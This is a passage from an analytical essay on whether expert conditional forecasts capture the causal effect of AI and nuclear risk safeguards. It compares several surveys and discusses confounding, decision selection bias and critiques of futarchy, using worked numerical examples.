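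The improvement was also surprisingly uniform. On the study's scale from 1 to 5, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for all 24 risks, although discrimination, job losses and biological weapons call for very different remedies. Experts with specific measures in mind would probably have predicted more varied improvements. Many seem instead to have assumed a better-run world and lowered every risk by a similar amount. Saeri and colleagues note that the highest risks fell furthest in percentage points, and offer three possible explanations: mitigations may work better on those risks, mitigations may already be under way, or high numbers may have more room to fall. They say their design can't distinguish between these.

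Saeri and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what their results mean. In the limitations, they state that they did not ask which mitigations would work or how feasible they were. In the conclusion, they write that experts judged that "pragmatic interventions and sensible regulations could reduce the worst-case risks". The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and lists stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination as implications that "experts point to". Experts did assign responsibility to AI developers and governments, and some argued for regulation in their comments, but the limitations section is the better guide to the results because the two scenarios contain no question about regulation.

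The study measures which risks experts expect to persist despite reasonable efforts to reduce them. One expert, for example, called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it. These judgements are useful for deciding where ordinary measures might not be enough, though they don't help anyone choose between those measures.

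### Conditions about AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) already has a panel that could answer more specific questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make monthly forecasts about AI. The panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about major risks and also included superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the main results, including forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

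These forecasts are conditional on how fast AI progresses up to 2030, with no policy specified. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave the following answers.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
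| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

FRI summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is accurate for the two later dates but not for 2030. It says the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress, which is a fairly cautious causal claim.

The slow scenario includes worlds where AI progress is slow because the current methods stop working, because a war cuts off the supply of chips, or because governments agree to a pause. Some of these worlds would be much more dangerous than others, and a forecaster has to average over them. A slowdown due to war might well make catastrophes more likely. The five-to-one ratio therefore doesn't estimate what a government would achieve by slowing AI down.

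Policy affects the answers indirectly. Forecasters on both sides argued that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some doubted that a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. Their forecasts already include future safeguards, but FRI's figures don't show how much they expected those safeguards to reduce the risk.

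In the same wave, FRI asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. These probabilities and the wave's catastrophe forecasts aren't enough to work out how a restriction would affect risk. Suppose that the risk in the rapid world is 1% by 2030 and that the chance of a restriction in that world is also 50%. The risk could then be 0.2% with a restriction and 1.8% without one, or the other way round, since both pairs average 1%. To tell which is right, FRI would have to ask for the risk given a restriction.

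A question that asks for the risk "given a government restriction" would need careful wording. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. FRI decided that the suspension did not count, because the question was about restricting a release and both models were already out. But a forecaster given that condition might easily have pictured something like the June order.

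The panel's next wave, on the benefits of AI, uses the same kind of condition. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which compares forecasts by economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, also includes a rapid-progress scenario. Someone considering a policy that would slow AI down would want the health and economic forecasts as well as the catastrophe ones. They would have the same difficulty applying all of them to the policy, because AI progress can also be slow for other reasons.

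The ninth wave also gives a rough check on the Delphi study's high estimates. FRI asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and no more than a 25% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance by 2030 of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their definition of catastrophe used the same financial threshold and a death threshold 20,000 times higher.

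Some of this difference comes from comparing an average with a median. Saeri and colleagues also concede that their experts were not trained forecasters and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The Delphi study also counted gradual and intangible harms that a question about an event leaves out. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could have called a continuation of ordinary online fraud catastrophic, to the extent that AI was responsible for it.

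A reader whose estimate of the risk is much lower than the experts' can't use the Delphi study's absolute risk reductions. The relative risks might apply better, but only if the reader and the experts have the same kind of catastrophe and the same measures in mind.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with people at FRI, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year before the post, FRI tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. FRI's experts thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected gradual improvement, and they were preparing a new test.

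The post also describes a way to derive causal forecasts from conditional ones. The forecaster considers other factors that might affect the outcome, such as whether the economy was already weak before an election, and makes a separate forecast for every combination. If the predicted outcome still differs when only the policy changes, the policy is presumably responsible. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. The method depends on including every important factor, and nobody has a reliable list of them for AI catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

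### Ratings of individual measures

Some surveys ask experts to rate measures one at a time rather than estimate probabilities. RAND, a US research organisation, ran a three-round Delphi study with 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy in January and February 2025, at about the same time as FRI's biological survey. The panel judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures meant to lower the chance of catastrophe by giving AI developers better incentives (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The harms considered included cyberattacks, misuse of biological weapons and loss of human control.

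The panel rated most categories as uncertain on both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them over successive rounds. It rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the two most promising categories. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

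These ratings can't be converted into a relative risk. An expert might give mandatory audits a low score because they think audits would miss dangerous flaws, cost too much, or never get through Congress. Only the first reason concerns the effect on risk. Someone who thought audits would halve the risk but never become law could give them the same feasibility score as someone who thought them useless. Romanosky and colleagues don't present the ratings as effect sizes, and they describe the effectiveness of such measures as uncertain.

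Judgements of feasibility also go out of date quickly. The federal government, which the panel had expected to do little, issued an order in June 2026 restricting who may use Anthropic's models. The order isn't comprehensive legislation, so it doesn't prove the panel wrong, but a panel that met after it might have rated government restrictions as more feasible.

Uuk and colleagues asked more directly about the effects of safeguards in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). In their survey, 76 experts judged whether each of 27 measures would be effective against several kinds of large-scale risk and whether it was technically feasible. The experts rated three measures highest, which were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release.

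Audits ranked near the top of one survey and, when mandatory, near the bottom of the other. The two panels may still agree about what audits do, because one judged effectiveness and technical feasibility while the other judged desirability and whether a legal measure was practicable in the United States. A measure can easily do well on the first set of criteria and badly on the second.

Unlike the bundled scenarios, ratings of effectiveness assess each measure separately, so a legislator with time for only one bill could see, for example, that experts rate audits above some alternative. But the ratings have no units. One expert may call a measure effective because it would cut the risk by a tenth, and another because it would cut it by two thirds. Experts may also all agree that a measure works but think it works only a little. Without a baseline, a time window and a level of compliance,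 readers can't compare a measure's benefit with its cost.

Combining the two kinds of survey by dividing the total reduction from the 272-expert study among measures according to their ratings would assume that the experts in the Delphi study imagined the measures that Uuk and colleagues listed, and that the ratings are proportional to effects. There is no evidence for either assumption. This method would also ignore how measures interact. For example, an incident-reporting rule may achieve little unless a regulator can act on the reports.

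### The designs compared

None of these studies gives the probability of a catastrophe both with and without a single named safeguard, which is what the legislator with the screening bill needs.

| Study | Condition or measure | Form of answer | What the answers can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus workshop | Policies on AI hardware | Probability of more than ten leading AI actors in 2030 | A tentative estimate of one step between a policy and a catastrophe |
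| Saeri and colleagues | Unspecified "pragmatic" efforts, or current practice | 100 points spread over five levels of harm, for 24 risks | Which risks experts expect to stay high despite reasonable efforts |
| Forecasting Research Institute, ninth wave | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | How far experts' fears depend on the pace of AI |
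| Romanosky and colleagues | 11 categories of law and policy | Ratings of desirability and feasibility | Which measures experts favour and consider achievable |
| Uuk and colleagues | 27 separate measures | Ratings of effectiveness and technical feasibility | An order of merit for measures, without the size of any effect |

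## The case that careful questions recover causal effects

A legislator has to vote on a DNA screening law before there have been enough AI-assisted epidemics to show whether such laws work. Whichever way they vote, they act on some belief about the law's effect. Defenders of conditional forecasts argue that without a forecast, nobody has written that belief down, so nobody can check it for consistency or compare it with a colleague's.

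In an example from Williams and colleagues, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at 30%, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good. A 2018 survey found that readers took the phrase "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Members of a committee who all agree that a screening law would "significantly reduce" the risk may disagree just as widely about the size of the reduction.

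The defence also depends on forecasters having some basis for their numbers. Nobody has seen a screening law stop an epidemic, but a biologist knows which steps in making a virus depend on ordered DNA and how hard it would be to manage without it. A forecaster can estimate how many attackers would give up after a refused order and how many would find another supplier. Righetti's model of bioterrorism assigns explicit numbers to steps like these, and a survey respondent can reason through them more loosely.

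Finally, a survey writer can tell respondents which reasoning to use. If respondents count only what the law changes, and ignore what its passage reveals about the world, they are estimating P(Y|do(M)) and not P(Y|M). An analyst working with historical data can usually adjust for a confounding factor only after measuring it, but a survey writer can tell respondents to hold it constant. On this view, confounding comes from badly worded questions, and better wording can remove it.

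### What a cost-benefit test needs

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) makes a cost-benefit case for conditional forecasts. Many proposed rules would make an AI company add protections once its model has shown a dangerous ability. Abaluck objects that a demonstrated ability may be a poor proxy for danger, or may appear only after the dangerous change has happened. A regulator who wants to act earlier has to weigh a definite cost, such as a delayed product, against a harm that may never occur. The probability of that harm is therefore a key input to the decision, and a forecast can supply it if it is accurate and as fully specified as a prediction-market contract.

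His template has five parts, which he illustrates with a biological disaster. The condition is that OpenAI gives general access to a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and checking the identity of people who ask high-risk biology questions. The outcome is an AI-assisted incident that kills at least a million people. The incident must happen by June 2029, and deaths anywhere in the world count. The fifth part is that access to GPT-7 must have been a necessary or substantial cause.

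Abaluck wants AI systems to make these forecasts. A public agency or its contractor would run several systems, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. A forecast above a set threshold would trigger a pause in development, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. He rates the best AI forecasters below proven superforecasters, a more cautious assessment than the one in the Astral Codex Ten post, and wants them tested against people before any regulator relies on them.

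How useful such a forecast is to a regulator depends on the measure they are considering. Suppose the forecast is 0.2% (an invented figure) and the incident would kill exactly a million people. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths, which is the most that any measure against this incident could avert. Blocking the release would avert nearly all of that toll, because GPT-7 can hardly cause an incident if nobody outside OpenAI can use it (although an attacker might use another model). But to estimate the benefit of refusal training or identity checks, the regulator also needs a forecast of the risk with those safeguards in place.

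Abaluck largely concedes this. He says forecasts of how a rule would change the risk are in principle more relevant to decisions but depend heavily on the rule's details. His own forecasts can indicate that some action is needed but "do not reveal the right action". His argument is therefore a good reason to ask conditional questions and word them precisely, but it doesn't establish that the answers measure a safeguard's effect. The nuclear survey tried to measure that effect directly.

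### What the nuclear survey asked and found

FRI ran the survey with Open Nuclear Network, whose analysts helped choose the policies. The second round, on policies, took place between June and August 2024, and 109 experts and 39 superforecasters completed it. Each considered the same six general policies, plus three for a region they chose. Under the survey's deadlines, for example, governments would finish the failsafe reviews by the start of 2026 and have the communications network running by the start of 2030.

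Participants were told to count only causal effects, but these could include indirect ones. They had to ignore any better relations that a Russia–US arms control agreement might signal. But if inspections under the agreement led the two governments to trust each other more, participants could count the added trust as an effect of the policy.

In separate questions, respondents estimated how likely governments were to adopt each policy, and how likely they would be if a non-profit received $500 million to promote it. The table shows the median estimates, first without the money and then with it.

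| Policy | Relative risk, experts | Relative risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network joining all nuclear-armed states | 0.75 | 0.85 | 15% → 25% | 10% → 18% |
| Failsafe reviews, in which every nuclear-armed state looks for ways it could launch by accident | 0.80 | 0.90 | 15% → 30% | 7% → 10% |
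| Joint risk assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a halt to high-risk uses | 0.80 | 0.93 | 20% → 30% | 9% → 12% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests | 0.90 | 0.95 | 6.5% → 10% | 5% → 7% |
| US president loses sole authority to order a nuclear launch | 0.90 | 0.97 | 10% → 20% | 4% → 5% |
| Treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 0.91 | 0.97 | 5% → 6.5% | 5% → 9% |
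| All six together | 0.50 | 0.58 | – | – |

Experts expected more from every policy than superforecasters did, but both groups expected the most from the communications network. Individual answers varied more than the two medians suggest. The middle half of the experts' estimates of the network's relative risk ranged from 0.49 to 0.9.

The participants' written reasons are the best evidence that they thought about mechanisms, because the reasons all concern what the policies would do. Supporters of the network pointed to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the two sides badly needed to communicate quickly. Sceptics replied that some governments have ignored the hotlines they already have, or might use a new one to spread false information. On failsafe reviews, participants mainly disagreed about how much of the total risk comes from accidents.

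The answers on presidential authority also support the causal reading. Under that policy, the president would need the approval of the vice president and the Speaker of the House before ordering a launch. Most participants thought this would reduce the risk, but 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought it would increase the risk, because the United States would respond more slowly in a crisis and its threats would be less credible. Someone who treated every policy on the list as a sign of a saner world would not have predicted an increase.

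Asking about adoption separately gives participants another way to express pessimism. Someone who thinks North Korea will never join the network can give a low chance of adoption and still say that the network would work. The question about the $500 million is also close to a real intervention, because a donor can decide to spend the money, whereas no one person can make nine governments join a network.

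Together, the answers give a rough estimate of what the donor would get. The median expert thought the money would raise the network's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, and that the network would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.85 points. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.085 points. If the catastrophe kills 10 million people, that is about 8,500 expected deaths averted, at about $59,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give about 800, at $625,000 each.

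These figures are only an illustration. They combine medians from different questions, and the adoption question allowed three more years than the effects question. Williams and colleagues also caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. A nuclear war could kill many more than 10 million people, and much of a policy's benefit might come from preventing these larger wars. Still, a cost-benefit test requires this kind of calculation, and nobody could attempt it without separate forecasts of effect and adoption.

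### Do the answers fit together?

The survey asked about each policy alone and about all six together, so we can compare the answers. If each policy removes the same share of the risk whether or not the others are in place, the relative risks multiply. Multiplying the experts' six medians gives about 0.35, but their median answer for all six together was 0.5. For the superforecasters, multiplying gives about 0.64, and the median answer for all six together was 0.58.

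Overlap between the policies could explain the experts' answers. The communications network and the failsafe reviews both guard against a launch caused by a false alarm, so if one catches the alarm, the other adds nothing. The six policies together would then reduce risk by less than multiplying their separate effects would give.

Overlap can't explain the superforecasters' answers, because they expected the six policies together to reduce risk slightly more than multiplying their separate effects would imply. This could happen if each policy blocked a separate route to war. The reductions would then add up, and the superforecasters' six reductions sum to 43%, close to the 42% they gave for all six together. They may instead have imagined a much friendlier world, despite the instruction, because only friendlier governments would agree to six such policies at once. But it would be odd for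 experts and superforecasters to hold opposite views about how the same policies interact.

The more likely explanation is that the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose one person gives two policies relative risks of 0.5 and 1, a second person gives 1 and 0.5, and a third gives 0.9 for both. The median for each policy is 0.9, and multiplying the medians gives 0.81. But if each person multiplies their own two answers, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.81, with a median of 0.5.

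Williams and colleagues also averaged each participant's relative risks for five of the policies, leaving out the one on presidential authority. The median superforecaster's average was 0.82, although the group's medians for the five policies average 0.92. For experts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.83. These gaps probably arose because many participants thought one or two policies would have a large effect but disagreed about which ones.

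Those individual averages allow a better check. Five numbers that average 0.82 can't multiply to more than about 0.37 (0.82 to the fifth power). So for at least half of the superforecasters, the answers for the five policies multiply to 0.37 or less, well below the group's median of 0.58 for all six together. For at least half of the experts, they multiply to 0.24 or less, compared with a median of 0.5 for all six. Both groups therefore seem to have expected considerable overlap, and the apparent disagreement between them disappears.

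Participants could also produce this pattern without reasoning through mechanisms. They may take 10% or 20% off the risk for any policy that sounds sensible, but hesitate to take off much more than half for any package, however many policies it contains. FRI could test this by asking about pairs of policies. The network and the failsafe reviews overlap a lot, while the network and the fissile material treaty hardly overlap. If participants reason through mechanisms, the combined reduction they forecast should fall further short of what multiplication gives for the first pair than for the second. If they are just picking reasonable-sounding numbers, the shortfall should be similar for both pairs.

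### The screening question, rewritten

The table below shows the question from FRI's biological survey, rewritten for the legislator, who is voting only on a US screening law. Respondents forecast the outcome twice, once for a version of the world in which the law passes and once for one in which it fails.

| Line | Wording |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Humans cause an epidemic that begins in 2029 and kills more than 100,000 people. |
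| Measure | A US law requires every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its customers and their orders. |
| Date of introduction | Congress votes on 1 June 2027. If the law passes, it takes effect on 1 January 2028. If it fails, Congress passes no similar law before 2030. |
| Reason for the result | The law passes or fails by one vote, depending on whether a supporter's flight is cancelled. |
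| Compliance | Inspectors send test orders to every company each year and fine those that fill dangerous ones. Estimate the share of orders that companies will screen properly, write it down, and use it in your forecast. |
| What stays fixed | Up to the vote, everything except the flight is the same in both versions, including AI systems and their safeguards, foreign laws, and the number of people who want to cause an epidemic. |
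| What may respond | After the vote, anything may change as a result of the law. Attackers may order from abroad, companies may improve their screening, and other countries may copy the law. |
| What to ignore | Do not adjust your forecast for what the result of the vote suggests about the government or the level of danger. |
| Answer | Give the probability of the outcome in each version, and explain how the law accounts for any difference. |

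The cancelled flight helps respondents follow the instruction about what to ignore. If a law passes because of a cancelled flight, respondents can infer almost nothing from its passage about how competent the government is or whether a laboratory has had a near miss. The nuclear survey, by contrast, left participants to imagine how hostile governments had come to agree. It is easier to construct a scenario in which chance decides the outcome for a law than for a treaty, because one vote in Congress can decide whether a law passes.

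The compliance line specifies how the government enforces the law and lets respondents judge how well enforcement works. Telling them that 90% of companies comply would be simpler, but the legislator can only vote for a law, not for 90% compliance. Respondents might also infer from high compliance that the government is well run, which would bring back the confounding. The nuclear survey's description of the communications network had a similar problem because it specified that every nuclear-armed state would be "actively participating". Sceptics who doubted that governments would use the network were therefore partly disputing the condition.

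Under the lines on what stays fixed and what may respond, the worlds with and without the law are identical until the vote and can differ only after it. If respondents also had to hold attackers' behaviour constant after the vote, they would ignore orders placed abroad and overestimate the law's effect. If they could let the two worlds differ before the vote, they might imagine the law passing in the world with more competent companies, and credit the law with what those companies do.

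Respondents to this question use their own expectations about AI, which are the same in both versions up to the vote. FRI instead asked its respondents to suppose that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. FRI could add that assumption to both versions of this question if it wanted to know how the law would perform in a more dangerous world.

The drawback of careful questions is their length. The nuclear survey already took the median participant nine hours over its two rounds, and FRI paid participants an average of $525. If each safeguard needs nine lines of instructions, a panel can consider only a few, so someone must first decide which safeguards are worth asking about.

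### Did participants follow the instruction?

Telling people to count only causal effects doesn't guarantee that they will, and some participants in the nuclear survey didn't. One argument they gave for the test ban treaty was that mutual acceptance of it signals better diplomatic relations and a willingness to cooperate. One participant called a commitment not to test "a small signal of nuclear restraint" and so lowered their forecast slightly. Participants also argued that ratification of the fissile material treaty indicates improved relations among the nuclear powers. The survey had given almost exactly this inference as an example of what to avoid.

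Some arguments about relations were within the rules. One participant pointed out that the test ban would mainly stop North Korea's tests, which might improve its relations with other countries. Better relations would then be a result of the treaty. The two kinds of argument can sound nearly the same, which may be why some participants mixed them up.

It is hard to tell how much this affected the results, because Williams and colleagues list the arguments with sample quotations but don't count how many people made each one. Participants may also have taken signals into account without mentioning them in writing. The medians for the two treaties were about 0.9, so even if the true effect were zero, the error would be only about a tenth of the baseline risk, though the signal would then account for all of the treaties' apparent effect.

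The project asked about arms control between Russia and the United States in both rounds, which allows a rough comparison. In the first round, 49 experts gave a median relative risk of 0.8 for an agreement between Russia and the United States or NATO. The second round added an instruction to count only causal effects, and the median was again 0.8 among the 25 experts asked about a successor to New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. If such an agreement is a sign of better relations, participants who followed the instruction should have given answers closer to 1 than those in the first round.

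But the comparison is weak evidence because the two questions described different agreements. The first covered any agreement signed by 2030 that limited the number or location of nuclear weapons or their delivery systems. The second described a treaty with inspections, ratified by the start of 2027. The stronger treaty might itself reduce the risk more, which could have made up for the signal that participants were leaving out.

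Other first-round answers are more encouraging. The median participant thought a summit between hostile governments would leave the risk unchanged, even though participants in that round were free to consider what an event signalled, and a summit would seem an obvious sign of improving relations. Perhaps they expected summits anyway, so hearing of one would tell them little. But many people may also already think mainly about what an event would cause, in which case they hardly need the instruction to do so.

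Nobody can score causal-only answers against what later happens, but FRI could run an experiment to test whether its instruction to count only causal effects changes people's answers. It could give the same policies to two randomly chosen groups and show the instruction to only one of them. Both groups would also forecast the effect of a measure that could signal good intentions but do almost nothing, such as a non-binding resolution in which Congress praises biosecurity research. Someone counting only causal effects should give the resolution a relative risk very close to 1. If the two groups gave the same answers throughout, the instruction would be having no effect, and their answers on the resolution would help to show why. An answer near 1 would suggest that people ignore signals without being told to, and a clearly lower answer would suggest that they count signals even when told not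 to.

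## The case that the answers report correlation

A forecaster who wants a good score on a question about the screening law has to allow for whatever led Congress to pass it, so the honest answer to a scored question is P(Y|M), not the law's causal effect. On this argument, the better respondents are at forecasting, the more they will infer from the law's passage, and the less the gap between their answers will measure the law's effect.

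### How wrong the gap can be

Two invented examples show how large the error could be. In the first, there is a 50% chance of a hidden danger, such as a group trying to make a virus. Intelligence agencies would know about the group, but forecasters wouldn't. Congress has an 80% chance of passing the screening law if the danger is present and a 20% chance if it is absent. If the law doesn't pass, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 2% when the danger is present and 0.2% when it is absent. The law halves both risks, to 1% and 0.1%.

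A forecaster who learns that the law has passed should raise the probability of the danger from 50% to 80%. If the law fails, that probability drops to 20%. The honest forecasts are therefore:

P(Y|M) = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.82%

P(Y|not M) = 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%

The law halves the risk wherever Congress passes it, yet it appears to raise the risk by nearly half.

In the second example, the law has no effect on the risk. There is a 50% chance that the government is competent. The risk is 0.2% if it is and 2% if it isn't. A competent government passes the law with probability 0.8 and an incompetent one with probability 0.2. The forecasts are then 0.56% if the law passes (0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2%) and 1.64% if it fails (0.2 × 0.2% + 0.8 × 2%), so the law appears to cut the risk by 66%.

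| | Hidden danger, law halves the risk | Competent government, law does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if the law passes | 0.82% | 0.56% |
| Forecast if the law fails | 0.56% | 1.64% |
| Apparent relative risk | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| Risk if someone imposes the law from outside | 0.55% | 1.1% |
| Risk if someone blocks it from outside | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| True relative risk | 0.5 | 1 |

When a law cuts the risk by the same share in every future, the apparent relative risk is the true one multiplied by a selection ratio. This ratio is the risk that futures where the law passes would have had without it, divided by the risk in futures where it does not pass. In the first example, the selection ratio is 1.64 ÷ 0.56, or about 2.9, which more than cancels the law's halving of the risk. In the second, it is 0.34, which accounts for the law's whole apparent benefit.

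The useless law's relative risk of 0.34 is close to the 0.32 in FRI's biological survey, but the two aren't directly comparable, because FRI compared a world with the safeguards to one where the question left them unstated. Measured that way, the useless law's relative risk is 0.51 (0.56 ÷ 1.1). For it to be 0.32, a competent government would have to be about eleven times as likely as an incompetent one to adopt the law, which seems unlikely. So selection probably doesn't explain all of FRI's result. But if the real world resembled the second example, safeguards that cut the risk by 44% would produce the 0.32, and a reader would think they cut it by 68%.

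Selection can make a safeguard look worse or better than it is, and nobody knows which effect is larger in the published surveys. It makes the treaty in the Metaculus workshop's blackmail story look worse, and it made the test ban look better to some participants in the nuclear survey. Both effects may influence the same forecast and partly cancel, in which case the forecast could be roughly right by luck.

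### Hanson's decision markets

Economists knew about this problem before anyone applied conditional forecasts to AI safeguards. In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, the economist Robin Hanson describes how traders could advise a government on whether to move troops. One contract pays $1 if the government moves troops and war follows. Another pays $1 if it moves troops, whatever follows. If the first trades at 6 cents and the second at 30 cents (invented prices), the implied chance of war if the troops move is 20%. Another pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay, and the government compares the two chances. Hanson also proposed a system of government based on this principle, which he called futarchy. Voters would define national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that traders expected to increase it.

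In the same slides, Hanson warned of what he called decision selection bias, which arises when traders think the people deciding will use information the traders don't have. In a later post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he illustrates it with a board that may dismiss its chief executive. Suppose two situations are equally likely (the numbers are invented). In one, the company's shares will be worth $100 if the board dismisses the chief executive and $90 if it doesn't. In the other, they will be worth $140 after a dismissal and $145 without one. The board knows which situation it is in, but the traders don't. Given what the traders know, dismissal is slightly better, with an average share value of $120 against $117.50. But the board will dismiss only in the first situation, so the accurate prices are $100 given dismissal and $145 given no dismissal, which makes keeping the chief executive look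 better by $45 a share.

The board in this example makes the right choice every time. Selection requires only that decision-makers know more than the forecasters, not that they be foolish or panicky.

Hanson concludes that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that isn't in the prices. The hidden-danger example fits this. Forecasters who knew the danger was present would put the risk at 1% with the law and 2% without it, and those who knew it was absent would say 0.1% and 0.2%. In either case, the difference between the two figures would be the law's true effect. Hanson's main remedies are to let people with inside information trade, to announce when the decision will be made and use the prices just before it, or to have the prices determine the decision.

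He also thinks harmful cases are rare. As evidence, he draws a set of diagrams that vary how the two share values are related, and in most of them following the market leads to the right decision. But the diagrams are hypothetical, so they don't show how often real decisions resemble the harmful cases.

Surveys about AI policy can't easily use any of the three remedies. Legislators may see classified intelligence or an AI company's unpublished test results, which survey participants generally don't see. FRI's survey closed in early 2025 but asked about safeguards in 2028, which leaves governments up to three years to learn things that will affect which laws they pass. And no government has promised to base its choice of laws on a survey's results.

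### A fundamental flaw or a minor one

Conditional forecasts can reflect correlation rather than causation even when no one has secret information. A 2015 essay, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, describes hypothetical bets on whether North Korea will attack the United States with nuclear weapons, depending on whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush wins the presidency. There are seven equally likely scenarios, and everyone knows the list. In each one, who becomes president has no effect on whether an attack happens. Clinton wins in three scenarios, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. Traders should therefore put the risk at one third under Clinton and one quarter under Bush, and voters who followed the market would pick Bush even though their choice wouldn't change the risk.

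The common cause is whether the North Korean leader is still in power. Traders will learn this only after they place their bets, but before the election. According to the essay, however, the prices would be right, at least in theory, if everyone knew that the market alone would choose the president.

The blogger Dynomight rejects even this in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Suppose traders can buy contracts on two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on any flip. Someone has rigged coin B to give the same result every time, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads and a 41% chance that it is tails. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and pays $1 per contract if it lands heads. Anyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

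Coin A is better by one percentage point, but a trader who expects others to find out how coin B lands should pay more for coin B. If the news is good, the price will rise, the organiser will flip coin B and the contract will pay. If the news is bad, the price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. The price of coin B therefore depends mostly on what happens if the news is good.

Dynomight also offers a proof, for a single market, that no system of payouts can fix this. A trader pays some amount, the market closes at some price, and an outcome follows. The organiser can make the payout depend on all three in any way, except that bets must be cancelled and refunded if the closing price is below a fixed threshold.

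To illustrate the proof, suppose two traders are bidding on a contract that pays out if a year passes without an epidemic, and that refunds them if a screening law doesn't go ahead. Both think there is a 50% chance that the price will close above the threshold, in which case the law goes ahead, and both put the risk of an epidemic in that case at 0.4%. They disagree about what the risk would be if the price closed below the threshold and the law were in force anyway. One thinks it would still be 0.4%, and the other thinks 2%, so their estimates of P(Y|do(M)) are 0.4% and 1.2%. But they disagree only about the case in which they would get their money back, so they expect the same return from any contract the organiser could write, and no payout can make both of them bid what they believe about the law's effect.

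This conclusion follows from the assumptions in the amended proof. Dynomight amended it after a reader noticed that the traders must agree on the full joint distribution of prices and outcomes above the threshold, not just on the average outcome. The proof shows that prices can't always equal causal estimates when cancelled bets earn only a refund. It doesn't show that a market will choose the worse policy, and one commenter argued that futarchy only needs the market to choose the better one. The proof also assumes a fixed threshold, but when two policies compete, each one's price is the threshold for the other. Dynomight thinks the proof extends to that case.

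The two-coin example concerns the choice itself. Nate Soares replied that its reasoning fails for the trader whose own bid puts coin B in the lead. That trader can't treat the high price as a sign that someone else has good news. If they pay 61 cents without any news, they may cause the organiser to flip a coin they value at 59 cents. Dynomight accepted that someone who knows they are placing the last bid should bid honestly, but worried that people would then wait until the last second to bid.

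Bolton Bailey, a user of Manifold, a site where people bet on questions that users write, tested the example there. Bailey arranged to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed. The price of coin B soon rose to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user tried to close the gap by setting up more markets, but failed. As Dynomight had predicted, traders paid far more for the coin that everyone knew to be slightly worse. But Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were right by the time trading closed, when they determined which coin would be flipped.

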